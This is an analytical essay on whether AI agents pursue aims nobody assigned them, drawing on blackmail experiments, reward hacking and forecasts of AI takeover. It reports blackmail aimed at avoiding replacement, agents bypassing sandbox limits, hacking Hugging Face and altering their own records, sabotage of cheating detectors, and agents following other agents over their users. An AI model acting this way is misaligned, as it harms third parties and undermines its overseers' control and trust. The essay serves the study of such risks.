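None of the five steps includes a date, but Christiano's forecasts do because he also claims that AI may soon automate AI research. Better systems would then build better ones, and within months people might face AI far more capable than themselves. He thinks there's roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching that point within a year if development doesn't slow down. He also thinks no single current approach to controlling such a system has better than even odds of working.

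On the first night of his lectures, he told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter, and that people would be unable to stop them, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. His estimates need some care because they answer different questions:

| When | Question | Christiano's estimate |
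|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Risk over one year, all things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Risk over three years, all things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | Risk over one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Risk over three years if development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

In September he described the numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. The coin-flip estimate is much higher than 15% partly because it assumes nobody slows down, and he hopes governments will. He wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have better safeguards.

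The warning carries some weight because it comes from Christiano, who had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He seems to have changed mainly his view of the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the dates. Faster progress doesn't show that training gives AI systems aims of their own, but it makes it more urgent to find out whether it does.

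### Where each side most needs evidence

The people who expect a takeover most need evidence for step 4. Demand can explain why companies build agents with broad goals, and training can explain why those agents are persistent, but neither shows that they have aims of their own. Their critics have different weak points, depending on which step they dispute:

| Who | Step in dispute | Evidence that would help them most |
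|---|---|---|
| Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 4: training may instil wider aims | Models that keep pursuing something after it stops serving any task they were given |
| Drexler | 2: wider goals pay more | Companies that use bounded services and keep up with rivals that use broad agents |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2: fewer checks pay more | Companies that keep effective checks even when rivals drop theirs |
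| Bengio and colleagues | 3: training rewards persistence | A system without agency that matches agents on hard problems |
| Shanahan and colleagues | 4: training may instil wider aims | Apparent aims that disappear when the model plays a different character, even after long training on hard tasks |

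## Whether present models pursue aims nobody gave them

Researchers can already partly test the claim that training may give models aims that go beyond their task. They have put models in charge of an invented company's email, had them trade simulated shares and asked them to choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes. In 2026, OpenAI's research agents broke into real computer systems outside their assigned tasks, and the company and outside investigators later studied what the agents had written during the break-ins.

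### Four explanations for unrequested conduct

An agent can do something nobody asked for without having an aim of its own. For example, if a manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, it might delete a colleague's photographs to do so.

| Explanation | Why the agent deleted the photographs | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It mistook them for duplicates | Correct information |
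| Ambiguous instructions | "Free up space" seemed to cover them | A clearer instruction |
| Over-eager pursuit of the assigned goal | It knew they were off limits but couldn't reach the target without deleting them | An easier target, credit for stopping, or the end of the task |
| Independent aim | It wanted the space for a purpose the manager knew nothing about | Possibly none of these, because the purpose doesn't depend on the task |

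The last column gives possible ways to tell the explanations apart. Researchers can change one thing, such as the wording of the instruction, and run the test again. The best evidence for an independent aim would be behavior that continues after the task has ended, appears in unrelated tasks, or makes the agent worse at its assigned task. More than one explanation can apply, since an agent might both misread a rule and pursue its task too aggressively.

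Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI told reporters in August that monitoring this text more closely would help it "understand what the model's actual goals are". However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere showing that the chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's motives accurately. Pachocki argues that a model has no direct incentive to hide its plans there if developers never reward or penalise the reasoning itself. He says the method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

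### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model handled a fictional company's email and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

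*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that such behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The variations on the scenario are better evidence for this than the headline rates. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models almost never did anything harmful. If simple error had caused the behaviour, it should have appeared then too. Adding explicit rules against such conduct reduced it without ending it, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

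In a separate scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose plans fitted the models' instructions better than their employer's new plans did. The models faced no threat of replacement, and pursuing their assigned goal too eagerly is enough to explain the leak.

One version of the blackmail scenario is harder to explain that way. The replacement model would have had the same goal, so the old model didn't need to stay in service to achieve it. Some models resorted to blackmail anyway. This is the strongest evidence in the study for an independent aim of staying in operation, although a model might also have doubted that its replacement would do the job as well.

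### Contrived tests and chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran one of those projects, reviewed video recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's apparent sentences followed prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, want AI researchers to avoid three faults they see in the ape research: reading human traits into other agents, relying too much on anecdotes and having no strong theory of what they were testing.

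The blackmail study is open to at least the first and last of these criticisms. An inbox with an imminent threat and a guilty secret resembles the start of a thriller, and on the role-play view the model may just be continuing the story, including the scheming in its chain of thought. Calling the reasoning "deliberate" assumes what the experiment was meant to test.

The criticism about relying on anecdotes applies less well to this study, because it reports rates and compares them with control conditions. Anthropic also had a reason for making the scenario contrived, since a test of whether a model will ever blackmail someone has to give it an opportunity. The resulting rate shows what a model can do under unusual pressure, but it doesn't measure how likely an office assistant is to blackmail its user.

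Models may also recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending-machine simulation. Anthropic looked for this by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If it had only been playing a role for the test, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem useful.

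Later models have done better on these scenarios, but that result has the same weakness. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found very little of this misconduct, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing tests, misconduct rose somewhat in some trials. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the model detecting that it is being tested.

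### Whether agents can keep a goal at all

An independent aim would matter most if a model could keep it for a long time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original instructions over time. They gave an agent a goal and then exposed it to competing goals, or first had it work on something else that would help later. They compared its actions with a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens.

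All the agents drifted to some degree, and they drifted more when the setting required them to adapt over a long period or pressured them to change course. The researchers found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns from their own recent record as that record grows. An agent that has spent a long time buying one kind of share may keep buying it after the reason for doing so has gone. This is a kind of error, though someone who saw only the later purchases might suspect a secret preference.

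*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer models instructed to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. They kept to the goal well even under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, they often drifted too.

This is evidence against a strong, stable aim in those models, because such an aim shouldn't depend so heavily on whose notes the model is reading. It isn't entirely reassuring, though, because the study notes that an agent prone to drift might mistake an instrumental goal for its main one, which is one way over-eager pursuit could turn into an independent aim. The study also notes that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily currently limits the danger from deceptive agents. As models get better at keeping the goals people assign, they may also get better at keeping any other goals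 they have.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues asked how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. They first tested the separate skills that a task needs, then worked out how well a model with those skills ought to do on the whole task. Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. Its measured skills imply that it could reach 40 cm, random choices would reach 20 cm, and it actually reaches 35 cm. In simplified form:

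```
goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (possible − random)
                  = (35 − 20) / (40 − 20)
                  = 0.75
```

The heights are invented, but the real tests also found that most models didn't make a full effort and that encouraging prompts helped only moderately. The test distinguishes a model that can't do something from one that doesn't fully try. It measures effort toward goals that people have assigned, so a low score could come from carelessness or, in principle, from effort spent on something else.

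### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, looked for preferences directly. The researchers described hundreds of possible outcomes and repeatedly made models choose between two of them. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. The more often its choices follow this pattern, the better a single scale of value, called a utility function, can describe them.

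More capable models gave more consistent answers. Some of those answers implied values that no developer is likely to have intended. For instance, GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

Forcing a model to choose can create some of this apparent preference, because a model that would otherwise call two lives equal has to pick one. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values shift with the way a question is presented. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over different wordings and orders to reduce such effects. Random answers wouldn't become more consistent as models improved, so the consistency they found probably reflects something the models learned.

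What the models learned need not be an aim, because a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. A stronger test would give an agent an ordinary task, such as planning deliveries, in which it could favour an outcome it had ranked highly only by doing the task worse. If the agent repeatedly did the task worse to favour that outcome, the ranking would start to look like an aim. The study supports only the weaker claim that the models have unintended preferences.

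### Models that learn to game their grading

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, is hard to classify because the model may be pursuing its assigned goal too aggressively, or it may have learned to pursue the score instead. These two aims lead to different behavior only when doing the task honestly would earn a lower score.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code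 for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

The sabotage didn't help with the task, and nobody had trained the model to do it. By the definition used here, this is evidence of an independent aim, and the most direct experimental support for the claim that training can instil one. But the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the result shows that this can happen, not how often it happens in ordinary training.

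A further experiment suggests why this happened. The researchers trained another version of the model with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. One plausible reading is that the first model had learned to act like a character who breaks rules, while the second had learned only that these particular rules didn't apply. That would fit the role-play view, although the first model kept up the role across different kinds of work and did damage in some of them.

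### OpenAI's agents outside their limits

When Anthropic published the blackmail study, it knew of no comparable misconduct by models in real use. OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened during research and testing rather than in products, but they involved real computer systems.

| When | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | A long-running research model repeatedly acted outside its limits | Paused internal access, then restored some of it with new safeguards |
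| July | Agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| Summer | Agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions | Reviewed the incidents and warned the agencies |
| 20 September | An agent that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot | Paused training of its most capable models again |
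| 28 September | A new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of the company's safety standard | Announced a delay to its release |

OpenAI built the first of these models to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model improved a method for training small language models. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and then submitted its results on GitHub.

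The conflicting instructions explain why the model considered GitHub at all. They don't make the case truly ambiguous, because under OpenAI's own rules a user's instruction outranks text the model finds elsewhere. They also don't explain why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier. Earlier models gave up at the same barrier, so the main difference seems to have been persistence.

In another case, the same model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It told the user what it was doing and why, which a model hiding its own aim would have had reason to avoid. The best explanation for this case is that the model pursued its assigned goal too eagerly.

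OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model kept to its limits for longer. This is the kind of change one would expect if the misconduct were due to error, so at least some of it probably came from forgetting.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident was far larger. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tests in which an agent had to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into outside services. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol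 also took part.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the events of 7 to 13 July using transcripts from about 1,300 agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 70,000 messages between them. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

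The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data had been affected, and found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI team had seen some of the forbidden activity as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

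### Which explanation fits the July agents

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but much of what they did there was connected to the tests. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

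```
(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47
```

Some of this difference may reflect time, since an agent stuck on a task has longer to find the message board. Still, an agent with an unrelated aim would have had about as much reason to join in after an easy task as after a hard one. The pattern is what we would expect from over-eager pursuit, because agents that could succeed by ordinary means mostly did so.

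Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They also altered records of what they had done. This extra work gained them nothing, because OpenAI's own scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer.

Hiding a cheat from a scorer makes more sense if the agents were trying to pass by any means than if they were trying to solve the security problem. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. This is some evidence that the agents had learned to aim for a high score, which was not the aim the developers intended. The learned aim was narrow,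 though, and stayed close to the assigned task.

Other agents strayed further from their tasks. Some stopped reasoning about their own test and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. No person had told them to strengthen a swarm, so this part of the incident comes closest to an independent aim.

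The agents seem to have picked up that aim from one another. One hesitated because attacking an outside company was beyond what its user had asked for. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if that agent had the authority to permit the attack, which it did not. The newer models in the goal-drift study took on a weaker agent's drift in a similar way. In both cases, the new direction came from what the model had just read.

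Some agents refused to join. One called the activity "clearly unethical", and others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. When an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. Pachocki cites this as a boundary the agents respected while crossing others. Because the agents ran largely on the same model, their different choices are evidence against a single hidden aim they all shared.

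OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If the model were pursuing an aim wholly independent of its instructions, changing them shouldn't reduce the rate so much, unless the model also behaved better because the setting suggested closer supervision.

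Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. It also raises the question of whether the model would have resisted being turned off if that had kept it from getting a good score. But an agent might resist only to finish its job, like the coffee-fetching machine. To rule this out, researchers would have to cancel the test first and then see whether the agent still resisted.

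### The pauses and the autumn incidents

OpenAI stopped many research runs in July and restarted them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and required automatic monitoring of more of its training. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI made these changes partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it had early evidence that its coming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

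More incidents came to light over the following weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens of cases in which agents had taken unauthorised actions online, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Until late September, all the activity OpenAI had disclosed dated from before 20 July, so it was still possible that the new safeguards had solved the problem.

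On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search test got limited access to the internet and consulted a public chatbot. Asking for help is an obvious way to do better at a search task, so over-eager pursuit of the task it was given can easily explain the incident. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a second pause in training its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that training had resumed.

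The cases involving American government websites are harder to judge. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found software developers' keys for government data but gathered only public information. Other agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. An agent told to collect and share information might do that because its instructions were vague or because it was too eager, and it is impossible to tell which without the exact instructions.

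The research firm Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Kahn reported it. An unprompted attempt to get money would be more worrying than a search agent consulting a chatbot, because money is useful for so many goals. But the agent's assignment matters here too, since a badly contained security exercise could produce the same attempt.

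OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This also partly tests the explanations. If agents break rules mainly because stopping earns them nothing, rewarding them for stopping should reduce rule-breaking, while an aim unrelated to the task would be less affected. The early results are mixed. According to Pachocki, GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

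## Signals that would mark the change

OpenAI could judge GPT-6.1 Astra against a standard it had already set, but no single standard exists for the wider change from assistants to systems with broad goals. Agents could work with less supervision, people could give them wider goals, or models could start pursuing aims that nobody assigned. Each change would leave different evidence. For example, a company whose agents begin finishing month-long projects learns very little about the agents' aims, though it learns a lot about their abilities.

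### Greater autonomy

| Signal | Measure | Latest reading | What would count | Possible false alarm | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Human working time for tasks that a model completes half the time | About 40 hours (November 2026) | A month or more, with similar results on ordinary jobs | Test tasks are tidier than real work | Anyone with access to the model and a good set of tasks |
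| Fewer human checks | Share of an agent's actions with no apparent human involvement | About 27% of sampled tool calls (February 2026) | A rising share among consequential actions | A person reviews the work later, in another system | AI companies and the businesses that run agents |
| More irreversible actions | Share of actions that nobody can undo | About 0.8% of the same calls | A rising share in real use, especially without approval | Routine emails, or tests with pretend money | Mostly the same companies |

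Outsiders can see which tools developers publish and download, but not the tool calls. Stein used download counts to estimate that action tools rose from 27% of all agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

That rise overstates the change in consequential actions, because many action tools only edit files and a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool. Public tools can still give early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did so in ChatGPT. Stein has also tried the method with British financial authorities, on tools for financial transactions.

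### How METR measures task length

The best-known measure of how AI performs on longer tasks is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear result that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, it counts as a 6-hour task (the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9).

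An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write that curve is:

```
p = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^b)
```

p is the chance of success, T is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, so p is one half when T equals H, whatever the value of b.

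Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 1:

```
10-hour task:    1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%
40-hour task:    1 / (1 + 1)    = 50%
160-hour task:   1 / (1 + 4)    = 20%
```

A manager who needs work to succeed four times out of five should therefore limit this agent to tasks of 10 hours or less, a quarter of its headline horizon.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, though its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

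During 2026, models became too capable for the original tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

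METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

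### A worked extrapolation

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its future value is:

```
H = H0 × 2^(t / d)
```

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, d is the doubling time, and H is the horizon after time t. Taking a working week as 40 hours and d as 3.6 months gives:

```
after 3.6 months:   40 × 2^1      =  80 hours
after 7.2 months:   40 × 2^2      = 160 hours
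after 12 months:    40 × 2^3.33   ≈ 403 hours
```

By November 2027 the horizon would be about ten working weeks, but this estimate depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach only about 131 hours in a year, or just over three working weeks. With the January 2026 task set, METR estimated shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

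The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analyst treated the human task times. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put today's 40 hours anywhere from 17 to 92, and next year's projected 403 hours anywhere from about 175 to 930.

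The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of time horizons in one part of the scale is not strong evidence of a steady doubling in another.

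### The gap between test tasks and real work

The most serious doubt concerns work that no program can score. METR's update included some tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for one task, METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a developer can check the answer automatically, so it has improved models' coding and mathematics more than, say, their choice of research direction.

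Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. One reconstruction implied that by September 2026 the best models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9 minutes, so the projected figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

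Some of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. But other evidence also suggests that models struggle with real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Similarly, a new hire who can finish a self-contained exercise in a week might struggle with a week of the actual job.

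A one-month horizon on METR's tasks would be a much stronger signal if models also got better results on ordinary work. A higher test score alone would mostly show progress on checkable problems.

### Why a long horizon doesn't reveal an aim

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can act alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent five times as fast would finish a 40-hour task in one working day. Conversely, a personal agent that checks for flight changes every half hour can run for months, even if each check would take its owner one minute.

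The measure also does not show where a goal came from. METR sets every task and scores the agent on whether it did what METR asked. An agent with no aim of its own can get a perfect score, and so can one with a hidden aim that it expects to pursue later. A hidden aim, if it affected the score at all, might well lower it, because the agent put effort into something else or concealed its ability.

### Broader goals

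There is much less data on how broad the goals people assign are. The usage studies from OpenAI and Anthropic count tokens, turns and tool calls, but a tool call looks the same whether the user asked the AI to write a one-page report or to build up a business over five years.

| Signal | Measure | Latest reading | What would count | Possible false alarm | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
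| Standing mandates | Active agents whose assignment has no end date | No public count, but Dots have been available to $20-a-month subscribers since 2 December | Many owners leaving wide assignments in place for months | A forgotten price alert | Companies that sell personal agents |
| Budgets | Money an agent may spend, and how freely it may choose what to buy | $100,000 for the agent that runs Andon Market, with staff approving large purchases | Ordinary firms letting agents move money between projects without approval | A large budget for one narrow purpose | The firm, its bank and payment companies |
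| Self-chosen projects | Share of an agent's work that traces back to no request, saved instruction or event | Rare or absent in the early-2026 OpenClaw study | Agents regularly choosing, funding and dropping projects | A template or timer chose the project | The owner and the agent's provider, through its logs |

Standing mandates are the easiest of these signals to count but also the easiest to misread, because a simple price alert can run for years. A better count would record each assignment's scope as well as its length. Providers could have a model classify assignments this way, as they already do with conversation topics, though it would make mistakes here too.

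The amount of money an agent can redirect without asking is a better sign of a broad goal than the size of its budget. An agent with $10,000 to spend on one customer's flights has a narrower goal than one with $500 to spend on attracting customers however it chooses. An outside observer could start tracking this with the financial tools in Stein's data, a fast-growing group, but those data don't show who sets the spending limits.

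Of these signals, self-chosen projects would mark the largest change in how people use agents. The unwanted wedding trip in the earlier travel example was a small self-chosen project, but the manager could trace it to the request to keep travel in order. Suppose instead that a company tells an agent to find useful work. The agent starts a newsletter, drops it two months later to pay for market research, and then opens a shop. Nobody asked for any of these projects specifically, so the company has let the agent choose its goals as well as the steps to reach them.

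Carrying out a wide assignment well takes the kind of judgement that METR's open-ended tasks test, and models still do badly on those tasks. This may keep companies from giving models such assignments for a while. But companies can still give them to models that lack good judgement, as Bottleneck Labs' experiment, which produced 2,797 spam emails, shows.

### Independent aims

| Signal | Measure | Latest reading | What would count | Possible false alarm | Who can see it |
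|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same unassigned end in different settings | How often a model pursues it across unrelated tasks, instructions and characters | Learned cheating spread to sabotage in an experiment designed to make cheating easy | The same end in several settings, with nothing in the prompts to suggest it | Money or access that helps with every task anyway | Developers, and researchers with access to the model |
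| A cost to the assigned task | Results with and without a chance to pursue the suspected end | Some of OpenAI's July agents left their own tests to gather access for a group | Repeated losses by a model that could have done better | Error, distraction or goal drift | The same people, if they know the assignment |
| Persistence after instructions change | Behaviour once someone has cancelled or reversed the task | Some models blackmailed an executive even when their replacement shared their goal | The behaviour continues in a fresh session, after a clear instruction to stop | Old notes or messages still mention the task | Developers, researchers and, in simple cases, owners |

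Any one of these signals can have an innocent explanation. The evidence for an independent aim becomes strong when the same aim appears in all three tests.

Researchers who suspected that a model wanted computing time for its own sake could check in this way:

1. They give the model three unrelated jobs, such as planning deliveries, editing a manual and booking rooms.
2. In each job, they offer it extra computing time that can't improve the result and that costs it part of its score.
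3. In other runs, they offer something equally useless at the same price, such as a second printer.
4. They cancel the job, clear the notes and see whether the model still tries to get computing time.

If the model accepts the printer as often as the computing time, it probably accepts offers too readily. If it takes the computing time only in the delivery job, something about that job is probably the cause. Error, ambiguity or a tendency to accept offers would not easily explain a model that repeatedly paid for computing time in all three jobs, turned down the printers and kept trying after the cancellation. Researchers would still want to try different characters and wordings, in case the setting had suggested a story about a machine that wants to grow.

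The test works only if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Evidence from real use avoids that problem but usually lacks a control group.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search of its own records for misconduct by Claude shows how hard real evidence is to find and interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It then found a fourth that the scan had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

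At that scale, even a detector that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would raise about 480 false alarms, or 120 for every real incident. A looser search would give people more transcripts to check, and a stricter one could miss an important case, as the first scan did.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts also can't be used as a rate of misconduct elsewhere, because most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The four incidents may not be evidence of worrying aims either. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing the company is invented does real damage, but it may only be following the exercise.

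Outsiders couldn't have made this search, since Anthropic holds the transcripts, and they usually need a company's invitation to look inside. In the spring of 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that report's conclusion that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Such a motive need not be an independent aim, but the finding suggests that researchers should look inside the companies first.

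In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When limited ability is the main safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines several arguments that its models won't cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed by the company, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the harm. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

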